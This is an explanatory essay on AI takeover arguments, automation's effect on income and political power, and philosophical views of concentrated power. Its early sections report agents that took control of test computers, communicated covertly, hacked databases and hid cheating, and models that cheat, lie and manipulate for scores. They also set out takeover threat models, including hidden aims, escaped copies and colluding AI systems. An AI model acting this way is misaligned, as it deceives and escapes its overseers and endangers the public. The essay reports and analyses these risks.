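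Even an AI system with an ambitious goal might do better by trading for what it needs than by taking it. If it tried to seize a power station, it could fail, and its owners might then shut the system down. The argument that AI would attempt a takeover therefore assumes a system that plans far ahead and expects to win. That argument becomes stronger as AI gains an advantage over the people who might resist.

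### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Alexander Turner and colleagues expressed part of this argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They model an agent that moves between states, each of which gives it a reward, and study the choices that would earn it the most reward. The reward function, which lists the reward for each state, represents the agent's goal.

A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads to one final state, or keep running, which lets it choose among three others. Only the final state affects its reward. Take any four different rewards and assign them to the four final states in every possible order. Of the 24 orders, six give the highest reward to shutdown and 18 give it to another state. Keeping running is therefore the best choice for three-quarters of these goals. If there are n final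 states besides shutdown, the proportion is

n/(n + 1),

which is 99% when n is 99. The result doesn't depend on the size of the rewards, and no goal in the list mentions survival.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as, roughly, the average reward that an ideal agent could obtain from it over many possible goals. If each state's reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, that average is 1/2 after shutdown and 3/4 for an agent that keeps running, because it can pick the best of three states. Their theorems show that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to move towards states with more power in this sense.

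The result is correct, but it is far from a prediction that AI will take over, because it counts possible goals without measuring how likely training is to produce each one. A developer who trains a system to shut down on request wants one of the six orders that favour shutdown, and the other 18 matter only if the training fails. The theorems also apply to ideal agents. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the reasoning in 2022 to many less-than-ideal ways of making decisions, but they still had to count the possible goals that could direct those decisions.

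Power in the theorems means having options, not having power over people. An agent can keep its options open without taking away anyone else's. In a world with police and competing agents, an agent that tried to seize resources might soon have fewer options than one that didn't.

Turner has come to warn against reading too much into such results. In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), he argued that reward in training strengthens some kinds of behaviour, much as practice does, and that the trained system need not pursue reward itself. If he is right, a proof about which choices would earn the most reward is weak evidence of what a trained system will do.

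In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test Bostrom's claim. Gallow asked which choices an agent would tend to favour if its desires were chosen at random. It would lean towards choices that left less to chance, preserved its desires or gave it more choices later. Gallow found no tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that the argument supports Bostrom's fear of catastrophe only weakly.

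In *Power-Seeking Can Be Probable and Predictive for Trained Agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár replied to the objection about training. Many different goals can fit the same training record because they lead to the same behaviour in every situation that came up in training. Krakovna and Kramár considered a system that had learned one of these goals and had to choose, in a new situation, whether to shut down. They proved, under some simplifying assumptions, that it would probably avoid shutdown. The result depends heavily on those assumptions. If training tends to produce the simpler or more cautious of the goals that fit, counting all of them equally exaggerates the danger.

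### Evidence from trained systems

The theorems cannot establish which goals training produces, so the behaviour of actual models is more informative. In the lecture series *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, a model sometimes learns to cheat in ways that are harder to notice. Christiano helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but gave the lectures in a personal capacity.

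Much of the argument rests on an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. AI agents that OpenAI was testing ended up in control of the computers running their test. They communicated covertly through message boards, broke instructions, hacked into outside databases and covered up their cheating, according to Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*. Christiano thinks the incident unfolded almost as an attempted takeover would, with the main differences being that the agents did not treat people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely.

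In the Breakthrough Journal essay, two writers who say they have no special expertise in AI see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. They regard AI as a powerful tool that people can misuse and that can do terrible damage without being self-aware. Their point about volition doesn't answer Christiano, whose argument requires only that systems pursue high scores by whatever means work. The omissions Christiano lists are a better reason for doubt. An agent that takes over a test to get a better score has gained control of computers it wasn't supposed to control, but it may have no reason to seek control of a country.

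Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. Christiano thinks realistic policies would lower the risk but leave it exceptionally high, and that an attempt to overthrow a government could come as early as 2027. Both this figure of 50% and the 23% for a seizure by people are expert judgements rather than measured frequencies. They can't be added together, because the 23% assumes that alignment has succeeded.

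### A seizure by people and a takeover by AI

*Extreme power concentration a map and research directions* quotes Davidson's point that the two dangers follow nearly the same steps. In both, developers build superhuman AI and it seizes power, either for a small group or for itself. The table lists some of the differences.

| Step | Seizure by a small group | Takeover by AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Developers build superhuman AI | Yes | Yes |
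| Source of the aim to take power | People give it to the systems | It arises in training, against the developers' wishes |
| Starting position | The group may already hold office, command troops or run a company | The systems have only the access that people give them or that they can gain |
| Means | Automated forces, hacking, persuasion, new weapons | The same |
| Who rules afterwards | People, for as long as the systems obey | The systems |

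Because the steps are shared, some warning signs would be the same. An auditor who found a military AI concealing its real aim might not be able to tell at first whether a person had given it that aim or the aim had emerged by accident. In both cases the plan succeeds because machines can carry it out without the agreement of soldiers and officials.

A human plotter starts with a large advantage over a misaligned AI. A president can order the army to install a system, while a misaligned AI would have to break in or wait for somebody to install it. But a human plotter is easier to catch in some ways, since a person has colleagues and a bank account and can be arrested. Copies of an AI could run in many data centres at once, which is one reason Christiano thinks shutting down an escaped system would be harder than it sounds.

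Rivalry between countries also offers less protection against AI systems than against people. Chinese and American generals would be unlikely to join forces against both of their governments. Cotra suggests that misaligned systems running the two armies might do so even if they had different goals, because each could achieve more of its goals by sharing power with the other than by leaving people in charge. Humanity would then lose power without a single ruler taking over. Many systems with different aims could divide the world among themselves, much as states do now.

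A human coup could also lead to an AI takeover. A group might carry out a coup with AI systems that seemed loyal but had hidden aims. Forethought thinks such a coup could well succeed until the systems took power from the people who had ordered it.

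## Who gets the income when machines can do all the work?

Most people could lose economic and political influence even if no person or machine seized power. If machines did all the work, nearly all income would go to their owners. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that this ownership would become ever more concentrated. They build on the economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2013 that the rich save more than the poor and earn better returns, so inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next unless wars, taxes or spendthrift heirs interrupt it. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past, when capital needed workers, but is probably right about a future in which it doesn't.

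### Hammers and hands

Capital here means everything productive except labour, such as buildings, machines and chips. In the past, each extra piece of capital earned less than the last, because a worker with only two hands gains little from a third hammer. So the more the rich accumulated, the less they earned on each dollar, which limited inequality. Extra capital also made workers more productive and raised their wages.

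The strength of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, the measure of how easily production can replace labour with capital. Economists often write output, Y, as

Y = [aK^p + (1 − a)L^p]^(1/p),

where K is capital, L is labour and a is the weight of capital. The elasticity is 1/(1 − p). If capital and labour each earn what their last unit adds to output, capital's share of income is

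aK^p/[aK^p + (1 − a)L^p].

Let a be 0.4, and let capital grow from 1 to 16 while labour stays at 1.

| | Output | Capital's share | Wage | Income per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital = 1, any elasticity | 1 | 40% | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Capital = 16, elasticity 0.5 | 1.6 | 4% | 1.54 | 0.004 |
| Capital = 16, elasticity 2 | 4.84 | 73% | 1.32 | 0.22 |

When the owners' capital grows 16-fold, their income falls to less than a sixth of its former level if the elasticity is 0.5, but rises almost ninefold if it is 2. With an elasticity of 2, wages also more than double, from 0.6 to 1.32, so labour's share of income can fall while wages rise. As capital grows, its share of income falls if the elasticity is below 1, rises if it is above 1, and stays constant if it is exactly 1.

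Piketty's argument requires an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1, but the historical evidence is against this. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has not been a close substitute for labour, at least in the United States. Capital's share of income in rich countries has also stayed between about 20% and 40%. If machines had been able to multiply without workers, growth should have accelerated with each improvement in technology, but the leading economies have grown at a fairly steady rate.

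Trammell and Patel expect robots and AI to push the elasticity above 1 because a robot, unlike a hammer, doesn't need a person to operate it. "Full automation", in their sense, requires only that every product has a machine-made version or a close substitute for one, and that capital is abundant. It doesn't require people to stop working.

### When wages fall

In the example, only the quantity of capital changes, and more capital always raises wages. Wages can fall when the technology itself changes. The economist David Ricardo told the British Parliament in 1819 that machinery would not hurt workers, but by 1821 he had concluded that it was "often very injurious to the interests of the class of labourers". Krugman (2026), in *Technology, Capital and Skills*, restates Ricardo's point in modern terms, explaining that a technology that strongly favours capital can lower wages even as it raises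 total output.

Suppose the elasticity is 2, and a new technology raises the weight of capital, a, from 0.4 to 0.7 and makes the whole economy 20% more productive. Before anyone builds more machines, output rises from 1 to 1.2 and the wage falls from 0.6 to 0.36. The wage returns to 0.6 only once the capital stock has almost quadrupled. Workers may therefore gain in the end but earn less for years or decades first.

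If a machine can do everything a worker can, no employer has a reason to pay the worker more than the machine costs. If mass production cut the cost of a humanoid robot to $1 an hour, a person competing with it for every job could earn at most $1 an hour. That dollar might buy much more than it does now, because robots would also make goods cheaper, but land and energy could remain expensive if the machines needed them too. Some employers might not want people at any wage. In a June 2026 interview with Patel, Trammell said that a person who did one-tenth of a job more slowly or less reliably than the machines doing the rest would slow production or make the whole product less reliable.

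Past automation was slower than this. The other guest, Alex Imas, directs research on the economics of advanced AI at Google DeepMind. He said that American companies took about 20 years, from 1920 to 1940, to replace telephone operators with equipment that already existed, and that many of the operators ended up in worse-paid work. Imas considers such gradual job loss one of the worst possibilities politically, because governments would treat a sudden jump in unemployment of two or three percentage points as an emergency and respond to it.

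Some commentators fear that mass layoffs would also shrink the economy, since people without wages buy less. Imas worked out that this would happen only if the owners of capital reached a point where they wanted to buy nothing more and also stopped investing. That is hard to believe in a world where new data centres and factories earn high returns.

### How far capital's share could rise

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI could raise the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1, and that capital's share of income could then reach 70%, but disputes that it would reach 100%. That would require either that machines be perfect substitutes for people, so that people have no advantage in any task, or that capital keep growing faster than labour forever.

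Capital stops growing when the return on another machine no longer covers its cost. That return has to cover wear, the loss in value when a better model makes the machine obsolete, and enough profit to make saving worthwhile. Albrecht thinks leading AI hardware could plausibly lose 30% of its value a year. If savers want another 3%, a new machine has to return at least 33% a year.

If we treat the figures in the example with an elasticity of 2 as annual, the return on an extra unit of capital starts at 40% and falls towards 16% as capital grows. Investment beyond replacement stops when the return reaches 33%, by which point the capital stock has roughly doubled and capital's share is just under half. If machines lost only 7% of their value a year, the required return would be 10%. The return would never fall that low, so capital would grow without limit and its share would approach 100%.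 An elasticity above 1 is therefore not enough to produce the future that Trammell and Patel describe.

The calculation is somewhat unfair to them because it counts the cost of obsolescence but not the benefit. A chip becomes obsolete when a better one arrives that does more work for the same money. Albrecht recognises that rapid progress has both effects and doesn't claim to know which is larger. The disagreement also matters less for most workers than it might seem. If capital's share rose from 40% to 80%, workers' share would fall from 60% to 20%, even if capital never took the rest.

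### Work that people want people to do

Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, doubts that demand for human work will disappear. In 1810, 81% of Americans worked in agriculture, and two centuries later about 1% did. Machines replaced most farm workers, food became cheaper, and people moved into jobs nobody in 1810 could have imagined. Thompson expects people to keep preferring other people as artists, entertainers and lovers, and to value human work more when machine-made goods are everywhere.

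Imas has some experimental evidence for this preference, from a study in which people bid real money for an art print. When they were told that only one copy existed, they offered much more for it if a person had made it than if AI had. When there were 500 copies, offers for the human work were much lower, while those for the AI work barely changed. Imas suggests that buyers were paying for a connection with the artist. Patients might likewise pay for a doctor who gives them the news in person, even if software does the paperwork and the diagnosis. But an experiment with art prints cannot show how much of a whole economy such work might support, and Imas says that economists lack the data to estimate this.

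The outcome depends on how people spend the money that automation saves them. If the price of machine-made goods falls by 90% and people buy five times as many, they spend half as much on them and have more left for human services. If they buy 20 times as many, they spend twice as much. Computing has so far followed the first pattern. The number of transistors has grown at least a trillionfold, but according to work by the economist Chad Jones that Patel cites, the share of the economy spent on computing has been falling. AI may have reversed this, since an H100 chip costs more to rent than it did three years ago.

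Trammell thinks new products will keep people spending on goods made by machines. A Mongolian economist in 1400 might have predicted that automation would soon give everybody enough horses, yurts and yogurt, and that people would then spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented many other things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending.

What investors buy could matter more than what consumers buy. A billionaire who wants to build factories on the Moon needs robots rather than human workers, and someone who reinvests nearly everything will eventually own far more than someone who spends it. Imas replies that rich industrialists have usually wanted to be admired and ended up funding libraries. Trammell answers that a few who kept reinvesting would be enough, particularly if they lived for a very long time or left their money in trusts that never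 spent it.

### Whether property would survive

Trammell and Patel also assume that people will still own the machines and that courts will still protect that ownership. Thompson finds it odd that AI could become so capable and still obey people and the property laws of 2025. In *Dos Capital*, thezvi lists such hidden assumptions, including that people stay in control of AI and can still invest sensibly when machines think much better than they do.

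AI systems might acquire property themselves. If the law allowed this, the systems that invested best would probably end up with most of the capital. If it did not, thezvi argues, they would find it hard to do business, and people would have to approve an enormous number of transactions or make them on the systems' behalf. Jan Kulveit, a researcher on AI risk, raised a similar objection in a comment on the essay, arguing that in a rapid transition, new kinds of capital would appear faster than human investors could understand them, and the AI systems would have better information.

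These objections limit the scope of the argument more than they refute it. Trammell and Patel explore what would follow from capital-driven growth under something like present law, and thezvi agrees that their conclusion follows if all their assumptions are granted. Without secure property rights, income would go to whoever controlled the machines by other means, which could be a government, a group that had seized power or the AI systems themselves.

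### Who owns the machines

If existing owners kept their property, the starting point would be very unequal. Trammell and Patel report that in 2023 the richest 1% of Americans owned 54% of the shares in listed companies held by American households, and the poorer half owned 1%. If all income came from shares and people owned them in those proportions, the average person in the top 1% would receive 2,700 times as much as the average person in the bottom half.

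Trammell and Patel expect houses, which many people own, to be a poor investment in an automated economy. A cheap house in Kansas City doesn't help produce chips, robots or electricity. Much of its price reflects its closeness to jobs and other people, and the building slowly decays. For the price of a median American house, about $411,000, a buyer could get more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

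The Gini coefficient measures inequality across a whole population, from 0 when everybody has the same amount to 1 when one person has everything. It is 0.42 for income before redistribution in the United States. Trammell and Patel suggest it could reach about 0.95 after full automation, even if everybody saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

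Differences in saving would then widen the gap. Suppose two families start with equal fortunes that earn 20% a year. If one reinvests everything and the other spends half its earnings, the first is nearly 14 times as rich after 30 years. Today, the second family's children could get well-paid jobs or start a company. In an economy that didn't need human workers or entrepreneurs, they would have no obvious way to catch up.

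Large investors may also have access to better investments. Privately held firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% in 2025. One reason is that much of a modern firm's value lies in secret technology, which small investors cannot assess. For example, an oil-rich sultan could buy a stake in xAI while it was private, but an ordinary American pension saver could not.

By June 2026 Trammell was less worried about this. Listed firms still made up more than 80% of the value of American companies, excluding tiny ones, and OpenAI and Anthropic seemed likely to list too. Anthropic listed in November. Savers can now buy its shares, although they missed its earlier growth.

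A cheap fund that holds every listed company would protect savers best if profits from AI spread across the economy. Imas contrasts electricity, whose benefits went mostly to the households and firms that used it, with social media, whose profits went mostly to the platforms. If open-weight models stay only months behind the leaders, AI could resemble electricity. But the fund would mainly help people who already had savings, and about 42% of Americans owned no shares in 2022.

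### The end of catching up

For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. Many of their workers produce little because they lack modern equipment, so imported machines and methods can raise output quickly. A country with a quarter of rich countries' income per person catches up in about 36 years if its income per person grows 6% a year and theirs grows 2%.

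Trammell and Patel argue that full automation would remove this advantage, a point they credit to the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz. A country's income would then depend mainly on how much capital its people owned. If people everywhere earned the same returns and saved the same share of their income, a country with a quarter of the rich world's capital per person would indefinitely have a quarter of the income per person too. Foreign companies might still build robot factories there, but most of the income would go to their owners abroad.

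Natural resources would help only some countries. Gulf states attract data centres because they have cheap energy, but owners of natural resources receive only about 5% of the world's income. Even if the poorest countries owned all of these resources, they would not be rich compared with the owners of machines. Foreigners also own some of the resources in these countries, including about half of South Africa's.

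Poor countries could also lose their export industries if robots in rich countries made the same goods more cheaply. Imas also sees a better possibility, in which cheap AI gives Nigeria the engineers, doctors and teachers it lacks. Mobile banking is already more common in Nigeria than in Germany, because Nigerians skipped an older stage of banking. The better outcome depends on access to models and to the compute to run them, which the poorest countries mostly rent from abroad.

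High returns could make even small savings valuable. At 30% a year, $1,000 grows to nearly $14,000 in ten years. Trammell therefore thinks poor countries should urgently buy shares in the companies that will gain from AI, while still spending on education in case automation takes longer than expected. However, the countries that most need such savings have the least money to invest.

### Governments that no longer need workers

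People's work gives them political influence as well as income. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares a future automated state with a country whose government gets its money from oil rather than from taxes on its people. Such a government has less reason to educate its citizens, keep them healthy or listen to them. The paper argues that AI would give governments and companies the same incentives on a much larger scale.

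A government can come to depend on one source of revenue long before that source dominates the economy. Around 1900, nitrate and iodine made up 14% of Chile's GDP but supplied half of the government's revenue. A state that taxed a few very profitable AI companies might similarly stop relying on income tax while most of its citizens still had jobs.

The comparison with oil is imperfect because an AI developer can't simply collect rent. Oil in the ground keeps much of its value if the owner does nothing, but an AI developer that stops spending soon falls behind competitors with better or cheaper models. Competition might pass much of the benefit on to customers, but it would not by itself give a government any reason to value its citizens' labour.

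Oil doesn't ruin every country. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it saves much of the proceeds in a public fund. A democracy that made similar arrangements before automation might keep them. But Norway is only a partial guide to a country where machines do all the work, because most Norwegians still work and pay taxes, and the state needs them as nurses, officials and soldiers.

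In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues extend this argument beyond money. A state also relies on officials to work out what to do and on soldiers and police to enforce its decisions, and its rulers have to worry about revolts as well as elections. In his comment on Trammell and Patel's essay, Kulveit argues that all these forms of dependence would weaken at about the same time as labour's share of income fell. If machines also produced most of what people read and watched, people might come to want things that were bad for them and vote accordingly.

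Unlike a coup, this could happen without anyone planning it. A ministry might replace its staff with machines to save money, and an army might buy drones to keep up with a rival. Each can be acting sensibly while citizens as a whole lose influence.

Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive. They argue that power can also come from the ability to do damage, which AI might spread widely by making biological weapons easier to build. They also argue that societies could deliberately preserve some less dangerous form of shared power, much as people go to the gym after machines have taken over physical work. Kulveit replies that biological weapons threaten people much more than they threaten a state that runs on machines, and that a government that feared its citizens for this reason would have a motive to watch and confine them. Kulveit's argument is stronger, because threatening to use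 a weapon that would mostly kill other citizens is a poor way to bargain with a government.

Pensioners are a better argument for optimism. They do little paid work and would be of limited use in a revolt, but rich democracies spend heavily on them because they vote. People can therefore keep political influence after they stop being economically useful, as long as those who enforce the law respect elections. At present, the enforcers are people who expect to grow old themselves. If machines replaced them, respect for elections would depend largely on whether developers had trained the machines to follow the law or to obey whoever was in office.

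Supporting everyone might cost little compared with the wealth of a fully automated economy. thezvi thinks a very small tax could keep all living people in great comfort, but points out that without any leverage, they would be relying on charity.

### The labour market in 2026

In the third quarter of 2026, American workers received 53.0% of the output of businesses outside farming, the lowest share since records began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026). The share peaked at 66.2% in late 1960 (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026). A broader measure, pay and benefits as a share of all income earned in the country, stood at 49.6%. On that measure, 2026 is likely to be the first year since 1929 in which workers receive less than half (Hindustan Times, *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*).

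Hourly pay and benefits still rose 1.0% over the year after inflation, even as workers' share fell. Another official index, which covers only wages and salaries, fell 0.4% after inflation in the year to June.

The labour share began to decline well before modern AI. It fell sharply from the late 1990s to the mid-2000s, levelled off for a decade after the financial crisis, and fell again after the pandemic. Audoly, Guerin and colleagues (2026), in *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share*, found that the latest fall resembled earlier ones in its relation to the business cycle and in how much of it came from shifts between parts of the economy. They put the latest fall at 1.6 percentage points in their post on Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog. The economist Gregory Daco thinks that recent productivity gains also predate AI, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Workers’ share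 of America’s income is at a record low*.

Economists disagree about why labor's share of income has fallen. The Boston Fed's *Market Power, Technological Change, and the Post-pandemic Labor Share Decline* (2026) finds that technology played some role across industries, with less evidence that firms' market power rose independently of technology. Part of the decline is due to accounting, because many doctors, lawyers and financiers now take their pay as business profits. In *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, econjared cites research that attributes about a third of the decline to this change.

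The AI boom may be lowering the labour share without replacing many workers. Domestic corporate profits before tax were 23.4% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier and reached a record 13.2% of domestic income. Technology companies earn much of these profits and employ relatively few people. Google's parent, Alphabet, made about six times as much profit as Walmart in 2025 with less than a tenth of the staff. Some of this effect could reverse if competitors eventually force down the profits of companies such as Nvidia, whereas jobs taken over by machines would probably not return to people.

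Employment data show little sign of mass replacement of workers. In September, American employers hired 5.4 million people and laid off 1.6 million, both little changed, and had 7.5 million vacancies (The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026)). Imas said in June that any effect of AI on employment was hard to see, apart from slower growth in jobs for junior programmers. That exception fits a prediction in *The Intelligence Curse* that companies will first stop hiring beginners and then cut more senior jobs.

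AI may affect wages before it affects employment. Economists at the investment firm Apollo found that since 2023 real wages had grown 6.7 percentage points more slowly in occupations highly exposed to AI than in less exposed ones, with no significant difference in employment. But only 11 of the 321 occupations they studied counted as highly exposed, according to Black Enterprise's *AI Could Hit Workers’ Paychecks Before It Takes Their Jobs* (2026). The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu sees no convincing evidence yet that AI is affecting wages, but he expects that it will. He also thinks evidence that it harms entry-level jobs is mounting.

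A more direct test of Trammell and Patel's claim is whether any product's whole supply chain runs without people. A factory may look fully automated while people still mine its materials, build its machines and write its software. Trammell says that when all these stages are counted, capital receives about half of what Americans spend on computers and electronics made in the United States, and that this share has been very stable. If that supply chain were fully automated, capital's share would move towards 100%.

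## Is concentrated power wrong if everyone is well off?

A very small tax on a fully automated economy might keep everyone comfortable, but it would not determine who was in charge. Suppose twelve people control the only superintelligence, which runs the factories, the police and the armies. Everyone else has a good home, excellent medical care and an income of $200,000 a year at today's prices. The twelve have never harmed anyone, but no election, lawsuit, strike or uprising could remove them, and they could stop anyone's income tomorrow.

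Many people would feel that something was wrong with this society even though nobody in it was poor. Philosophers disagree about what the wrong would be, and some of their theories imply that there is very little wrong with it.

### Enough for everyone

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that what matters is that everyone has enough, and that economic inequality isn't objectionable in itself. He called this view the doctrine of sufficiency, according to Rondel's *Egalitarians, sufficientarians, and mathematicians* (2016). By "enough" he meant roughly an amount that a person is, or could reasonably be, content with. Most people could reasonably be content with $200,000 a year, so on his view it wouldn't matter that each of the twelve had a million times more.

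Frankfurt accepted that inequality can have bad effects, such as giving the rich too much political influence. There is also a question of how long people will go on having enough. If there were a 1% chance each year that the twelve would stop the payments, the chance that the payments would last 50 years is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61%.

Someone who believes in sufficiency therefore has a reason to worry about the power of the twelve, but only because it threatens other people's comfort. They would no longer have that reason if the twelve were certain to keep paying.

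### How the twelve got their power

Robert Nozick thought that the justice of a fortune depends on its history. People are entitled to what they fairly acquired from unowned things, received through voluntary transfers or got back after a theft. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* retells his best-known example, in which a million fans each pay 25 cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain. Chamberlain receives $250,000, and it is hard to say how any injustice could have occurred. If a billion people each paid an AI company $20 a month, it would receive $240 billion a year through the same kind of voluntary payments.

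Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, added a limit adapted from John Locke. Nobody may take permanent ownership of an unowned thing if this leaves people who can no longer use it worse off, unless the owner compensates them. Nobody may take the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever they like for the water, or get around the rule by buying up all the water holes one at a time. But a medical researcher who makes a new drug from common chemicals may refuse to sell it, because other people can still get the chemicals.

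A superintelligence would be partly like the drug, because its developers could invent the software without depriving anyone of anything. It would also be partly like the water, because they might buy up most of the world's advanced chips and the best sites for power stations. Even then, Nozick would probably find no violation in the test case. He compares people's situation with roughly how well they would live if nobody owned natural resources, and an income of $200,000 is far above that.

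Nozick's remarks on patents give the twelve less support. He thought that people who independently invent the same thing should be free to use it, and that a patent should last about as long as others would have needed to make the discovery themselves. Today's leading AI developers are only a few months apart, so by this rule of thumb an exclusive right to the first superintelligence would last a few months. If the twelve had used force to stop their rivals from building another one, they would have violated the rivals' rights, however well those rivals now lived.

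Chamberlain's fans gave him only money, but the twelve also command the police and the armies. Nozick allowed one organisation to monopolise force in a territory if it came to dominate without violating anyone's rights and did little more than protect people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such a monopoly would have no competitors to keep its prices down, and that Nozick mentions no constitutional limits on it. Nozick would condemn twelve people who had carried out a coup, but would object much less to twelve who had become dominant by selling a good product and who left everyone else alone.

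### Incomes and political liberty

John Rawls set a stricter test for incomes. Under his difference principle, inequality is just only if the worst-off people are at least as well off as they would be under any other workable arrangement. If shared control of the same technology would give the worst-off $250,000 a year, the rule of the twelve is unjust even though $200,000 is plenty. If shared control would give them only $150,000, perhaps because rival owners would waste money on an arms race, the difference principle taken alone would favour the twelve.

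But Rawls did not want anyone to apply it alone. *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021) explains that he ranked equal basic liberties first, then fair opportunity to hold positions of authority, and only then this principle. He also argued that political liberties must have "fair value", meaning that citizens with similar talent and motivation should have roughly the same chance of influencing policy and holding office, whatever their wealth. In the test case, a gifted politician outside the group has no chance of either. Rawls would therefore reject the arrangement, even if everyone's income rose to $1 million.

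The philosopher Iason Gabriel has extended Rawls's theory to AI. Rawls meant his principles for a society's main institutions. Gabriel argues that AI systems should meet the same standards, including respect for equal rights and justifications that citizens can accept, because they now partly determine how those institutions work. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), he argued that developers should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse as fair, rather than try to discover the true morality and build it in. The systems in the test case are perfectly aligned with the wishes of the twelve. On Gabriel's view, that could be unjust even if the twelve had chosen good aims, because nobody else helped choose them.

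### Kind masters

Philip Pettit objects to the power of the twelve even if they never use it. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) starts from the Roman idea that a slave with a kind master is still a slave. One person dominates another if they have the power to interfere in the other's choices more or less at will. For example, an employer who could fire workers for their political opinions dominates them even while letting them say what they like, because they speak only with the employer's permission.

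Interference can also occur without domination. *Digital Domination* (2025) gives the example of a Metro passenger who unknowingly takes someone else's favourite seat. The passenger interferes with the other person's plans but has no power over that person.

Pettit thinks people need equal and adequate security in the choices that matter most in their society, such as speaking, associating with others, moving house and making contracts, but not protection from every possible interference. He considers their security adequate if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Sometimes the law provides this security, and sometimes the prospect of being shunned is enough to restrain a rich neighbour. The twelve would have little to fear from the law or from being shunned, so everyone else would have good reason to be careful around them, even with a larger income.

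Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies Pettit's idea to a superintelligence that rules by itself. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that if people were lucky, computers might keep them as pets. Sparrow replies that the pets of kind owners are still pets, and that an AI able to harm people whenever it wanted to would dominate them even if it was certain never to want to. Sparrow concludes that if superintelligence is a real prospect, people have a strong reason to stop the research that might produce it.

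In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) objects that the same reasoning would oblige people to hope that God doesn't exist, since nobody could overrule God either. Luck also imagines a future in which humanity grows decadent and, to protect its luxury, decides to attack any alien civilisation that has a superintelligence or is close to having one. A friendly AI would prevent the attacks only if it could act against human wishes. Such an AI dominates humanity, but Luck thinks it is plainly better than one that can't intervene. Parents likewise have power over their children that the children can't control, and few people want to abolish it. Luck concludes that people should want to be free, but not so free that nobody could dominate them for the right reasons.

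The galactic example shows that freedom from domination can have a downside. Because humanity as a whole is in the wrong, any ruler it could overrule would allow the attack. But the AI in the example judges correctly by assumption, and Luck is not confident that a real one would. The subjects of twelve ordinary people would have even less assurance that their rulers judge correctly. Unlike children, who grow up, the subjects in the test case also never outgrow their rulers.

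### Standing as equals

Elizabeth Anderson objects to what the arrangement does to relations between people. In a 1999 essay she argued that equality is meant to end oppression and let people deal with one another as equals, rather than to compensate them for bad luck. A citizen who wanted a new school or a change in the law would have to petition the twelve or please someone who knew them. Generous payments could make this relationship more comfortable but not equal. Pettit considers his view close to Anderson's, since he wants citizens to have equal security against one another.

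Niko Kolodny's view is similar, but it would give different answers if the test case changed slightly. He thinks the central wrong is subordination, in which one person ranks below another. As Pettit describes the theory, subordination requires a real relationship between individual people, and at least one has to respond to the difference in power, for instance by using it, welcoming it or submitting to it. If the twelve kept their control secret and never used it, they would dominate everyone in Pettit's sense without subordinating anyone. If an AI system ruled instead, people would not be subordinate to it in Kolodny's sense, because it isn't a natural person. Pettit's theory is more useful for hidden or automated power, where the people affected may not know whom to resent.

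| View | Concerned with | What would remove the objection |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt's sufficiency | Goods | A guarantee that everyone will go on having enough |
| Nozick's entitlement | How people got their goods | An innocent history and no coercion |
| Rawls's difference principle | Goods | Proof that no other arrangement would make the poorest richer |
| Rawls's fair value of political liberty | Power | Roughly equal chances to influence policy |
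| Pettit's non-domination | Power | A reliable way to check and remove the twelve |
| Anderson's equality of relations | Power and status | Equal standing as citizens |

### Good results and the right to rule

The twelve might reply that they govern better than any parliament has. The philosopher Seth Lazar distinguishes three questions about power, which *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) summarises as "what", "how" and "who". The "what" question is whether the powerful pursue acceptable ends. The "how" question is whether they follow proper procedures, such as giving notice, treating like cases alike and letting people contest decisions. The "who" question is whether they are the right people to hold the power at all. Universal comfort is a good answer to the "what" question, and the twelve could answer the "how" question quite well by setting up fair tribunals and obeying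 their rulings, but they would still have to justify why they should be the ones in power.

In his lecture *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), Lazar also asks on what basis today's AI companies consider themselves democratically authorised to develop such a disruptive technology. It would be too late to ask this once the twelve were in charge. The lecture therefore brings in an earlier decision, about whether the public wants anyone to build systems this powerful.

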